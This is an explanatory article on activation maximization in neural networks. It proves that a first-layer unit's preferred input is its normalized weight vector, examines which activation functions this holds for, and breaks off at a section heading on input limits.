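# When a hidden unit's preferred input is its own normalized weight vector, and why deeper units have no such formula

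## What is a hidden unit's preferred input, and how is it defined?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as scores for what the image might show. It consists of many small calculating steps called units, also known as "nodes" or "neurons". Training, not a programmer, sets the constants inside each unit, so anyone who wants to know what a unit responds to has to find out afterwards.

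A hidden unit's preferred input is the input that produces its highest response among all inputs of some limited size. For a unit in the first hidden layer, this is the vector of its incoming weights divided by the vector's norm. When the inputs are images, the weights also form an image, which researchers can look at directly. Deeper units have no such formula, so researchers search for their preferred inputs instead.

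### The parts of a network

We can write a grey-scale image ten pixels high and ten wide as a list of 100 numbers, x = (x₁, x₂, …, x₁₀₀), by reading off the brightness of each pixel row by row. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 100 dimensions. The square arrangement helps us see the picture, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it. We can also arrange any list of 100 numbers in a ten-by-ten square and view it as an image.

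A unit that reads this image holds 100 weights, one per pixel, and one further constant, its bias b. It multiplies each pixel by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b

The number z is the unit's pre-activation. The weights form the weight vector w, also called the unit's filter in work on images. The unit applies a fixed one-dimensional function f, the activation function, to z and outputs f(z). Ng's 2011 lecture notes for the Stanford course CS294A, *Sparse autoencoder*, use the sigmoid, f(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Another common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both functions are monotone, meaning that a larger z never produces a smaller output.

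Many units that take the same 100 pixels as input, each with different weights, form a layer. Ng's example has 50 units. Their 50 outputs are the input to the next layer, where each unit computes the same kind of sum with 50 weights, and so on until the output layer. The layers in between are called "hidden" because, as Ng explains, the training data contain no values for them.

So a first-layer unit's weights attach to pixels, while a second-layer unit's weights attach to the outputs of other units. Written out in terms of the image, the pre-activation of a second-layer unit is

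v₁f(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂f(w₂·x + b₂) + … + v₅₀f(w₅₀·x + b₅₀) + c

where v₁ to v₅₀ are its own weights, c is its bias, and each wₖ is now the whole weight vector of one first-layer unit. The 50 numbers v₁ to v₅₀ do not fill a ten-by-ten square, and there is no obvious way to look at them as a picture.

The dot product w₁·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in w₁ and x. For vectors of fixed length, it is largest when they point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The length of a vector, ‖x‖, also called the Euclidean or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is Pythagoras's theorem extended to 100 dimensions. The gradient of a unit's response at an image is a vector whose entries give how fast the response would rise if each pixel got slightly brighter. It points in the direction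 in which the response rises fastest.

For example, a unit that takes a two-pixel image might have weights w = (3, 4) and bias −1. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. The input (1, 0) gives a pre-activation of 3 − 1 = 2, and the input (0, 1) gives 4 − 1 = 3. Dividing the weights by their length gives the input (0.6, 0.8), which has a pre-activation of 1.8 + 3.2 − 1 = 4. All three inputs have length 1, and 4 is the highest pre-activation that any input of that length can produce.

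### Maximizing a unit's activation

The older way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep the ones that score highest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) listed problems with this method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the Université de Montréal. Somebody has to decide how many images to keep and how to combine them, and only part of each image may have caused the high score. A later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), illustrates the last problem with a picture of a bird on a branch. If the picture activates a unit, we can't tell from it alone whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch.

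Erhan and his co-authors saw no need to stay within a collection of existing images. They treated the question as an optimization problem over all possible inputs. Write θ for the network's weights and biases, which stay fixed after training, and hᵢⱼ(θ, x) for the activation of unit i in layer j when the input is x. They look for

x* = arg max hᵢⱼ(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here "arg max" means the input at which the maximum occurs, not the maximum value, and ρ is a fixed positive number. The 2009 report named this technique activation maximization, and it is still in use. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) restates the idea and also uses gradient ascent. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the technique as a way to generate "preferred stimuli" for the internal units of vision models with less computation than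 searching a dataset.

The word "stimuli" and the idea behind it come from neuroscience, where physiologists commonly characterize a nerve cell by the stimulus to which it responds best. Three years before the Montréal report, Berkes and Wiskott (2006) applied this practice to mathematical models of cells in the visual cortex in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*. They defined the "optimal excitatory stimulus" as the input vector of a given norm that maximizes the model's output, and connected the fixed norm to a fixed-energy condition that Stork and Levinson had described in 1982.

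We fix the norm because otherwise no input gives the largest possible pre-activation. For the unit with weights (3, 4), the input (0.6, 0.8) gives a pre-activation of 4. The same pattern gives 49 at ten times the strength, (6, 8), and 499 at a hundred times. Adding a sigmoid does not help, because its output approaches 1 but never reaches it. Without a fixed norm, an input's size can also matter more than its pattern. The input (1000, 0) gives 2,999 even though the second pixel, which has the larger weight, is zero. The project page *analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields* gives the same reason for constraining the input. According to the review *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, many living neurons also fire faster whenever the stimulus gets more energy or contrast, so it makes sense to hold the energy fixed while looking for the best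 stimulus.

The limit is therefore part of the definition, and it varies between papers. Erhan and colleagues fix the input's length at ρ, while Ng allows any length up to 1. For a first-layer unit with a monotone activation function, this difference changes only the strength of the preferred pattern. A different kind of limit, such as a cap on each pixel's brightness, can change the pattern itself. From here on, unless stated otherwise, the input's Euclidean length is limited to 1.

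The word "activation" also has two meanings here. A footnote in the Montréal report defines it as the total input to the unit from the previous layer plus the bias, which is the pre-activation z, while Ng uses it for the output f(z). If f is monotone, any input that maximizes z also maximizes f(z). For other functions, the two definitions can give different preferred inputs. Even a monotone f can create ties. For example, if a ReLU unit's pre-activation is negative for every allowed input, its output is always 0, so every allowed input is a preferred input under Ng's definition.

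"Input" here means the input to the whole network, even for a second-layer unit, which directly receives 50 numbers from the first layer. The first-layer formula would give that unit's preferred list of 50 numbers if they could take any values. But the first layer computes those numbers from an image, and there may be no image that produces the preferred list.

### A formula or a search

A first-layer unit's preferred input, w/‖w‖, is a closed form, meaning an explicit expression in the weights that gives the result directly. Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, call the term "commonplace, yet virtually devoid of rigor" and go through seven approaches to defining it. Everybody accepts an expression with finitely many symbols that uses only ordinary arithmetic, roots and a short list of familiar functions, but people disagree about infinite sums and more exotic functions. This disagreement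 doesn't affect w/‖w‖, which uses only arithmetic and a square root. For a ten-by-ten image, computing it takes 300 operations: 100 squarings, 99 additions, one square root and 100 divisions.

Gradient ascent, which Erhan and colleagues proposed for deeper units, searches for the preferred input iteratively. It starts from a random image and computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels. It then moves the image a small step in the direction of the gradient, rescales it to the permitted length, and repeats the process from the new image until the activation has almost stopped rising. This resembles training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The researcher has to choose the step size and the stopping rule.

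Gradient ascent finds only an approximation to the unit's preferred input, and possibly an approximation to the wrong image. The gradient only describes how the unit's activation changes near the current image, so the search can end on a local maximum, an image that activates the unit more than any nearby image but less than some image farther away. Erhan and colleagues point out that the problem is in general non-convex, so there is no guarantee against this. When different starting images lead to different results, they suggest averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

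The vagueness of the term "closed form" matters mainly when someone claims that no formula exists. Borwein and Crandall quote the objection that one can always define a new function to be the answer to a problem and then add it to the list of permitted functions. For example, one could define P(θ, i, j) as "the preferred input of unit i in layer j" and count that as a formula. A claim that no formula exists therefore has content only if it comes with a list of permitted functions and operations, or if it is restated as a claim about how much computation the answer takes.

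### Where the claim comes from

The mathematical core of the first-layer result is older than activation maximization. Berkes and Wiskott remarked in passing that the coefficients of the linear part of their model give the shape of the input that maximizes that part at a fixed norm. Erhan and colleagues observed that a first-layer unit's activation is a linear function of the input (which is true given their footnote), so the best input of bounded norm is proportional to the filter. They gave no proof and moved on to deeper units, their main subject.

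Ng wrote the formula out pixel by pixel. For hidden unit i, with Wᵢⱼ as the weight from pixel j, the best input sets each pixel to

xⱼ = Wᵢⱼ / √(Wᵢ₁² + Wᵢ₂² + … + Wᵢ,₁₀₀²)

Ng leaves the proof to the reader, who is told to "try doing this yourself". The network is a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input while keeping most of its hidden units near zero most of the time. It has only one hidden layer, so deeper units do not come up in that part of the notes.

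In *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*, Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016) come closest to justifying the formula w/‖w‖. They reason that the pre-activation is largest when the input x points in the same direction as the weight vector w, and that this direction also maximizes the activation because the activation function is monotonically increasing. They call w/‖w‖ "one of the possible solutions", which allows for the ties that a ReLU can produce.

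They wanted to use the formula in a training penalty that would push units towards smooth preferred inputs and away from noisy ones. The penalty required an expression in the weights that they could differentiate at every training step, and the formula provided one for the first hidden layer. They wrote that finding a closed form for higher layers is "difficult due to the non-linearity of the activation function", and gave this as their reason for applying the penalty only to the first layer.

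That half-sentence is the only explanation in the three early statements of why deeper units have no formula. It is weak, because "difficult" does not mean "impossible". It is also incomplete, because a first-layer unit has a non-linear activation function too, and the formula still holds for it. If non-linearity is the reason, it must be the non-linearity of the units between the image and the unit in question.

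Two claims need testing, each with a different kind of evidence. The first is that w/‖w‖ is a preferred input of every first-layer unit. A proof that lists the exact conditions it uses is enough to establish this. The second is that no closed form exists for any unit above the first layer.

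## Why is a first-layer unit's preferred input its own weight vector, scaled to length one?

Among all inputs of length at most 1, the pre-activation w·x + b is largest at x = w/‖w‖. The same input also maximizes the unit's output, because a monotone activation function never turns a higher pre-activation into a lower output. Paria and colleagues argue in this order but do not prove the first step.

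Either fact can fail while the other holds. The first can fail if the limit is on something other than the input's Euclidean length, and the second can fail if the activation function decreases anywhere.

### An example with two pixels

For example, if a unit has weights w = (3, −4) and bias b = 1, the length of w is 5, so its preferred input is w/5 = (0.6, −0.8). Negative pixel values make sense if zero stands for average brightness, as it often does in preprocessed images. The table compares this input with six others.

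| Input x | Length | Angle to w | Pre-activation | Sigmoid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −0.8) | 1 | 0° | 6 | 0.9975 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 16° | 5.8 | 0.9970 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | 37° | 5 | 0.9933 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 53° | 4 | 0.9820 |
| (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0° | 3.5 | 0.9707 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 90° | 1 | 0.7311 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 180° | −4 | 0.0180 |

The input (0, −1) uses only the pixel with the largest weight, yet it activates the unit less than an input that uses both pixels. Checking seven inputs doesn't prove anything about the others, so we need an argument that covers them all.

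### Proof by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality puts a ceiling on the dot product of any two vectors:

w·x ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖

El Ghaoui, in *Cauchy-Schwartz Inequality*, a page of an online textbook on optimization, proves it with a quadratic. If either vector is zero, both sides are zero. Otherwise, pick any number t and look at the squared length of tx − w, which can't be negative:

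‖tx − w‖² = t²‖x‖² − 2t(w·x) + ‖w‖² ≥ 0

As a function of t, the middle expression is an upward-opening parabola that never goes below zero. It therefore can't cross zero at two different values of t, which means that its discriminant is not positive:

4(w·x)² − 4‖x‖²‖w‖² ≤ 0

Moving the second term to the right and taking square roots gives the inequality.

Every allowed input has ‖x‖ ≤ 1, so w·x is at most ‖w‖ and the pre-activation w·x + b is at most ‖w‖ + b. The input w/‖w‖ reaches this maximum because w·(w/‖w‖) = ‖w‖²/‖w‖ = ‖w‖. In the example, the maximum is 5 + 1 = 6.

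No other input reaches ‖w‖. If w·x equals ‖w‖, then x must have length 1 and the discriminant must be zero. The parabola then touches zero at some t, where tx = w, so x is a multiple of w. Only w/‖w‖ and −w/‖w‖ are multiples of w with length 1, and the negative one gives −‖w‖. El Ghaoui states that equality holds whenever the two vectors are collinear, which is slightly too broad because collinear vectors can point in opposite directions. In the last row of the table, for example, (−0.6, 0.8) is collinear with (3, −4), but their dot product is −5.

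The dot product also equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors, so we can calculate how much w·x falls when the input doesn't point exactly along w. For an input of length 1 that is 10 degrees off, w·x is only about 1.5% below its maximum, because cos 10° is about 0.985. Most images are much further off than that. For a random direction in the 100-dimensional space of ten-by-ten images, cos θ is typically about 0.1 in size and is as likely to be negative as positive.

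### The same result from geometry and calculus

The inputs for which w·x equals a given value c form a flat surface perpendicular to w. This surface is a line if there are two pixels, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. When c is positive, the surface is a distance c/‖w‖ from the origin. As c increases, the surface moves in the direction of w through the ball of allowed inputs until it touches the ball at a single point and then leaves it.

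In the example, the surfaces are the lines 3x₁ − 4x₂ = c and the ball is a disc of radius 1. The line for c = 4.8 cuts the edge of the disc at (0.8, −0.6) and (0.352, −0.936). The line for c = 5 touches the disc only at (0.6, −0.8), and lines with a higher c miss it. A line that touches a circle at only one point is at right angles to the radius there. These lines are also at right angles to w, so the radius to (0.6, −0.8) must point along w.

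Lagrange multipliers turn this picture into calculus. To maximize the pre-activation over inputs of length exactly 1, we introduce an extra unknown μ, the multiplier, and write

L(x, μ) = w·x + b − μ(‖x‖² − 1)

At a maximum on the sphere, the gradient of L with respect to x must be zero:

w − 2μx = 0

Where the pre-activation w·x + b is highest or lowest on the unit sphere, w must equal 2μx for some number μ. Otherwise, part of w would point along the sphere's surface, and sliding x that way would raise the pre-activation, while sliding it the opposite way would lower it. If w is not zero, μ isn't either, so x = w/(2μ). Since ‖x‖ = 1, μ = ±‖w‖/2 and x = ±w/‖w‖. The pre-activation is b + ‖w‖ at w/‖w‖ and b − ‖w‖ at −w/‖w‖. A continuous function always has a maximum and a minimum on a sphere, so the maximum is at w/‖w‖ and the minimum is at −w/‖w‖.

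This calculation assumes that the input has length exactly 1. Ng also allows shorter inputs, but none of them maximizes the pre-activation. From any point strictly inside the unit ball, we can take a small step εw without leaving the ball, and this step raises the pre-activation by ε‖w‖².

The last argument needs only a gradient that is never zero, so it extends to some deeper units. According to *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, the gradient never vanishes in a layered network if the activation functions are increasing, no layer has more units than the one before, and the weight matrices are non-degenerate (roughly, no layer loses more information than its size requires). A unit's best input therefore lies on the boundary of the allowed set. If the limit is on total power (the squared length), the best input has the greatest power allowed. This gives only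 the length of the preferred input, whereas for a first-layer unit we also know the direction.

### The bias, zero weights and a different length

The bias adds the same number to every input's pre-activation, so it can't change which input has the highest pre-activation. Changing b from 1 to −20 in the example lowers the maximum from 6 to −15, but (0.6, −0.8) still produces it. Ng ignores the bias when introducing the formula, which is safe when looking for the input that maximizes the pre-activation.

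If every weight is zero, the formula fails because it divides by zero. The pre-activation is then b for every input, so the unit has no preferred input.

If the input's length can be at most r instead of 1, the preferred input is rw/‖w‖, which points in the same direction, and its pre-activation is r‖w‖ + b. This is because any input of length at most r is r times some input y of length at most 1, and its pre-activation, r(w·y) + b, is still largest when y = w/‖w‖. In the example, r = 10 gives a preferred input of (6, −8) and a pre-activation of 51. In their experiments, Erhan and colleagues set the length to the average length of the images in the dataset.

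### From the pre-activation to the output

Let z* = ‖w‖ + b be the largest pre-activation. Every allowed input has a pre-activation z ≤ z*, so if f is nondecreasing, then f(z) ≤ f(z*). Therefore w/‖w‖ also maximizes the output f(z), however curved f is. For example, the sigmoid squeezes the top two pre-activations in the table, 6 and 5.8, to 0.9975 and 0.9970 but preserves their order.

If f is strictly monotone, like the sigmoid, w/‖w‖ is the only preferred input, without the ties that a ReLU can produce.

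### A penalty in place of the limit

Researchers often penalize the input's length instead of limiting it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) looked for images that represent whole classes, such as a breed of dog. They maximized the network's score for the class minus λ‖x‖², where x is the image and λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses.

For the pre-activation of a first-layer unit, this problem also has an exact solution. Completing the square gives

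w·x + b − λ‖x‖² = b + ‖w‖²/(4λ) − λ‖x − w/(2λ)‖²

Only the last term depends on x. It is never positive and is zero only at x = w/(2λ), which is therefore the unique maximum. This input points in the same direction as before and has length ‖w‖/(2λ). In the example, λ = 0.5 gives (3, −4), the weight vector itself, and λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, −0.8). The penalty and the length limit give the same input when λ = ‖w‖/2, which is the value of the multiplier μ at the maximum. If we use one λ for a whole layer, units with larger weights get stronger images, whereas under the length limit all the images have the same length.

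The result w/(2λ) assumes that the penalty is subtracted from the pre-activation. If it is subtracted from the output f(z) instead, the best input of any given length still points along w, but the best length depends on f and b. For a ReLU unit with w = (3, −4), b = −1 and λ = 10, the best input is the blank image (0, 0), because any input that switches the unit on has a penalty larger than the output it produces.

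Maximizing a class's probability instead of its score can even change the direction of the preferred input. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same penalty but maximizes the logarithm of the class's probability, which depends on the scores of all the classes. Suppose two classes have linear scores with weights (3, −4) and (3, 0), and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The first class's probability then depends only on the difference between the scores, which is −4x₂ plus a constant. Its preferred pattern is (0, −1), because the first pixel raises both scores equally and so doesn't affect the difference. Simonyan and colleagues avoided probabilities because a class's probability can rise when the other classes' scores fall. They also tried maximizing probabilities and found the images less visually striking.

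### The gradient is the same everywhere

Brightening pixel j by some amount changes a first-layer unit's pre-activation, w·x + b, by wⱼ times that amount, whatever the values of the other pixels. The gradient of the pre-activation is therefore w at every input.

This makes a search easy as well as unnecessary. If we start the example at (0.8, 0.6), where the pre-activation is 1, and run gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1, each step adds (0.3, −0.4) and rescales the result to length 1. After five steps the input is about (0.77, −0.64) and the pre-activation is 5.87. There are no local maxima to get stuck on. With this step size, the only starting point of length 1 that fails is the exact opposite of the preferred input, (−0.6, 0.8), where each step shortens the input and the rescaling undoes the change. The basic update rule in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*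 has no rescaling. For a first-layer pre-activation, it would keep adding the same multiple of w, so the image would turn towards w while growing without limit.

If we maximize the output instead of the pre-activation, the gradient becomes f′(z)w, where f′(z) is the slope of the activation function at z. The slope varies with the input, but it is a single number multiplying the whole vector. A monotone f can therefore lengthen or shorten the gradient, or make it zero where f is flat, but can't change the gradient's direction.

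In a linear class score, a fixed weight vector shows how much each pixel matters. For a deep network, Simonyan and colleagues replace that vector with the gradient of the score at a chosen image. The gradient can point in a different direction at another image.

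## For which activation functions does the formula hold?

Where an activation function f is decreasing, its slope f′(z) is negative, so the gradient f′(z)w points opposite to the weight vector w. Gradient ascent on the output then moves the input away from w/‖w‖. Whether this changes the preferred input depends on where f is highest among the pre-activations the unit can reach.

### The exact condition

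Take a unit with non-zero weights. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no allowed input has a pre-activation above b + ‖w‖ or below b − ‖w‖. Every value in between does occur, because the input tw/‖w‖ has the pre-activation b + t‖w‖, and t can be any number from −1 to 1. The unit's highest output is therefore the highest value of f on the interval from b − ‖w‖ to b + ‖w‖. The input w/‖w‖ produces the right-hand end of this interval, so it is a preferred input if and only if

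f(b + ‖w‖) ≥ f(z) for every z from b − ‖w‖ to b + ‖w‖

Only w/‖w‖ reaches the right-hand end of the interval, so it is the only preferred input when f is strictly lower everywhere else on the interval. Likewise, only −w/‖w‖ reaches the left-hand end. But many inputs share any pre-activation z₀ strictly between the ends. They form the slice of the ball of allowed inputs where w·x = z₀ − b. The slice is a line segment with two pixels and a 99-dimensional ball with 100 pixels. If f is highest at z₀, every input in the slice is preferred. Requiring inputs to have length exactly 1 leaves only the rim of each slice, but doesn't change the condition on f if there are at least two pixels.

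The formula therefore holds for all non-zero weights and all biases exactly when f is non-decreasing. A non-decreasing f always satisfies the condition. If f is not non-decreasing, there are two numbers p < q with f(p) > f(q). The formula then fails for a unit with bias b = (p + q)/2 and any weight vector w of length (q − p)/2. The unit's pre-activation ranges from p at −w/‖w‖ to q at w/‖w‖, so −w/‖w‖ gives the higher activation.

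For a single unit, monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary, because f's behavior outside the interval doesn't matter. For example, the sine function increases between −π/2 and π/2, so the formula holds for a sine unit with zero bias and a weight vector no longer than π/2.

### Functions that never fall

The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) is a curve similar to the sigmoid, but it runs from −1 to 1. It also always rises, so each unit has exactly one preferred input. Erhan and colleagues relied on the same property in deep belief networks, where the probability that a unit switches on rises with its activation.

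Paria and colleagues explain uniqueness by invertibility, saying that an invertible function such as the sigmoid gives one solution, while a non-invertible one such as the ReLU can give several. For a ReLU unit, w/‖w‖ is the only preferred input exactly when b + ‖w‖ is positive, because the ReLU is then strictly lower at every smaller pre-activation. Otherwise all allowed inputs tie at 0. The first-layer pre-activation in their argument is w·x, without a bias, so b + ‖w‖ is ‖w‖ and inputs tie only if all the weights are zero.

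Early artificial neurons used a hard threshold, which outputs 1 if the pre-activation is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. This function is monotone too, so w/‖w‖ is always a preferred input, though rarely the only one. With w = (3, −4) and b = 1, for example, the blank image (0, 0) and the input (1, 0) also give 1.

Flat stretches in an activation function affect gradient ascent more than they affect the formula. If gradient ascent on a ReLU unit's output starts from a random image that leaves the unit off, the gradient is zero and the search returns that image unchanged. Maximizing the pre-activation avoids this problem.

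### GELU and SiLU

In *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) defined the GELU as zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random variable is at most z. They derived it as the average result of multiplying z by 1 with probability Φ(z) and by 0 otherwise. In *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017) proposed the SiLU, which uses the sigmoid in place of Φ. Both functions look like a smoothed ReLU with a shallow dip to the left of zero, so neither is monotone.

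The GELU decreases until z is about −0.75, where its value is about −0.17, and increases from there on. Its slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z), where φ is the standard normal density. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) gives the derivative of the slope as φ(z)(2 − z²), which is positive between −√2 and √2 and negative outside that interval. Far to the left, the slope is almost zero. It decreases until z = −√2, where *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) puts it at about −0.128, then increases to about 1.128 at z = √2, crossing zero once, near z = −0.75. Past √2, it decreases towards 1 and stays positive. The SiLU has the same shape, with a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28, according to Elfwing and colleagues.

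GELU and SiLU fall and then rise, so their highest value on any interval is at one of the two ends. The preferred input of a GELU or SiLU unit is therefore either w/‖w‖ or −w/‖w‖, and we can tell which by computing the output at both.

If b + ‖w‖ is zero or positive, w/‖w‖ is the only preferred input. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) shows that both functions are negative for every negative z. They increase from zero onwards, so no smaller pre-activation gives as large an output as b + ‖w‖. *Learning a Single Neuron for Non-monotonic Activation Functions* (2022) places both functions in a family of the form f(z) = zg(z), where g(z) + g(−z) = 1. For this family f(z) − f(−z) = z, so with zero bias the output at w/‖w‖ exceeds the output at −w/‖w‖ by ‖w‖.

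If b + ‖w‖ is negative, the preferred input can be −w/‖w‖ instead of w/‖w‖. The table gives the unit's output at both inputs for a weight vector of length 1.

| Bias | GELU at w/‖w‖ | GELU at −w/‖w‖ | SiLU at w/‖w‖ | SiLU at −w/‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.841 | −0.159 | 0.731 | −0.269 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.046 | 0 | −0.238 |
| −1.25 | −0.100 | −0.028 | −0.109 | −0.215 |
| −2 | −0.159 | −0.004 | −0.269 | −0.142 |

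For weight vectors of length 1, the formula fails when the bias is below about −1.08 for the GELU and about −1.50 for the SiLU, whose dip is farther to the left. At a bias of −1.25, for example, it fails for the GELU but still holds for the SiLU.

In the last row, the preferred input is reversed because the GELU unit's output is negative for every allowed input and −w/‖w‖ brings it closest to zero. This input solves the optimization problem, but a picture of it would be a poor guide to what switches the unit on. If we allowed inputs of length 3, the pre-activation could reach 1 and the preferred input would again point along w.

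In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) studied a generalization of the SiLU called Swish, zσ(βz), where σ is the sigmoid and β is a number that can be fixed or trained. After training a 32-layer ResNet image classifier with β = 1, they found that a large percentage of pre-activations fell between −5 and 0, where the dip is. This shows that networks use the non-monotone part of the function, but it doesn't show that the formula often fails, because a unit can have negative pre-activations for most images and still have a positive b + ‖w‖. We could find out how often b + ‖w‖ is negative in a first layer by computing it directly from the layer's weights and biases.

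The parameter β also moves the dip. At β = 0 Swish is z/2, which is monotone, so the formula always holds. For any positive β the minimum is at about z = −1.28/β, and *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives the function's value there as about −0.278/β. As β grows, the dip becomes shallower and moves closer to zero, and Swish approaches the ReLU. In another image classifier, Ramachandran and colleagues found trained values of β between 0 and 1.5, with a peak near 1. Two units with the same weights and bias but different values of β can therefore have opposite preferred inputs.

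### Functions that treat both signs alike, always fall or have peaks

For the absolute value, f(z) = |z|, the preferred input is w/‖w‖ if the bias b is positive and −w/‖w‖ if b is negative. The output is |b| + ‖w‖ in both cases. If b is zero, both inputs are preferred, because the unit responds equally strongly to any input x and to −x.

An activation function that always decreases makes −w/‖w‖ the only preferred input of every unit. Ramachandran and colleagues found two such functions, cos(z) − z and arctan(z)² − z, in an automated search. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, a 164-layer ResNet reached an accuracy of 94.1% with the first and 93.9% with the second, compared with 93.8% for the ReLU. It is unsurprising that they work, because replacing f(z) with f(−z) and changing the sign of every unit's weights and bias leaves the network's outputs the same. The change only turns the picture of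 the weights into its negative.

An activation function with a peak can give a whole slice of inputs the same maximum activation. Elfwing and colleagues also proposed the dSiLU, the derivative of the SiLU, which resembles a sigmoid but rises to about 1.1 near z = 2.4 before falling back towards 1. If w = (3, −4) and b = 1, the pre-activation runs from −4 to 6, so the best inputs are those with 3x₁ − 4x₂ ≈ 1.4. These include inputs as different as (0.8, 0.25) and (−0.2, −0.5). The formula's input, w/‖w‖, is not one of them, but its activation of about 1.01 is close to the maximum.

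With a sine activation, the formula can be wrong by almost as much as possible. In *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020) used sine units in networks that store a single picture. Each network takes the two coordinates of a point in the picture and outputs the colour there. They multiplied the first layer's weights by 30 at the start of training so that each sine would go through several periods across the picture. The review *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) describes the sine and this way of setting the initial weights as parts of one coordinated design.

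For example, suppose a sine unit has zero bias and a weight vector w of length 30. Its pre-activation ranges from −30 to 30, and the sine reaches its maximum of 1 at ten places in that range. The preferred inputs therefore form ten parallel stripes perpendicular to w, about 0.21 apart. At w/‖w‖, the output is sin(30), or about −0.99, close to the unit's minimum of −1.

### Units without a linear pre-activation

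So far the pre-activation has been a linear function of the input plus a constant. This is not true if a unit multiplies two linear functions of the input, or if the network normalizes the input before the unit receives it. It is also not true of radial-basis and maxout units, but both have their own closed forms.

A radial-basis unit measures how far the input is from a fixed point t, called its centre, and gives a higher output the closer the input is. A common choice is the Gaussian, exp(−‖x − t‖²/(2s²)), where s sets how quickly the output falls with distance. Wettschereck and Dietterich list as an advantage of such networks that the centres are interpretable as "prototypes". The output is highest at the centre, so unlike a linear pre-activation, it has a maximum even without a limit on the input. When inputs are limited to length 1, the preferred input is t if t is within that limit,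 and otherwise the nearest allowed point, t/‖t‖. For example, a unit with centre (0.3, −0.4) and s = 0.5 outputs 1 at its centre but only 0.61 at (0.6, −0.8), the same pattern scaled up to length 1.

For inputs of length exactly 1, the difference between the two kinds of unit almost disappears. Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992), in *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, expanded the squared distance between two vectors. If d is the distance from x to w/‖w‖, then d² = 2 − 2(w·x)/‖w‖, which rearranges to

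w·x + b = b + ‖w‖ − ½‖w‖d²

An ordinary sigmoid unit's output therefore depends only on the distance d from the input to w/‖w‖, and falls as d grows. This proves the first-layer formula again for inputs of length 1 and justifies calling the weights a template. Maruyama and colleagues also found that the sigmoid unit closely resembles a Gaussian one when b is below −‖w‖. Every pre-activation z is then negative, and for very negative z the sigmoid is nearly eᶻ. The exponential turns the term −½‖w‖d² in z into a Gaussian function of d.

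Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Maxout Networks*, introduced the maxout unit, which computes several weighted sums of the same input, each with its own weights and bias, and outputs the largest:

h(x) = max(w₁·x + b₁, w₂·x + b₂, …, wₖ·x + bₖ)

The jth sum can't exceed bⱼ + ‖wⱼ‖, so the output can't exceed the largest of these k bounds. If the mth bound is the largest, the output reaches it at wₘ/‖wₘ‖, which is therefore a preferred input.

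For example, take a maxout unit with two sums, one with weights (3, −4) and bias 1 and the other with weights (0, 2) and bias 3.5. Their highest values are 6 and 5.5, so the preferred input is (0.6, −0.8). If we raise the second bias to 4.5, the second sum can reach 6.5 and the preferred input jumps to (0, 1). At a bias of exactly 4, the two inputs tie. With the original biases, gradient ascent starting at (0, 1) stays there, at a local maximum of 5.5. We can still find the true maximum of 6 by comparing the two sums' highest values.

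The ReLU and the absolute value are special cases of maxout, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. A ReLU unit takes the larger of w·x + b and 0, and an absolute-value unit takes the larger of w·x + b and −w·x − b. Comparing the maxima of the two expressions in each pair gives the same conditions as before, on b + ‖w‖ for the ReLU and on the sign of b for the absolute value.

The maxout formula gives less information about a unit than the ordinary formula does. Goodfellow and colleagues show each unit of a network trained on handwritten digits as a row of several filters. The unit's preferred input is a scaled copy of only one of them, even though other filters may determine its output for most digits.

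## How does the answer change with the limit set on the input?

A unit's preferred input is its normalized weight vector when the limit is on the input's Euclidean length. If we cap the brightness of each pixel instead, the same weights give a different preferred input. The examples here use a unit with w = (3, −4), no bias and a monotone activation function, so the preferred input is the allowed input that maximizes 3x₁ − 4x₂.

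### Four limits on the same unit

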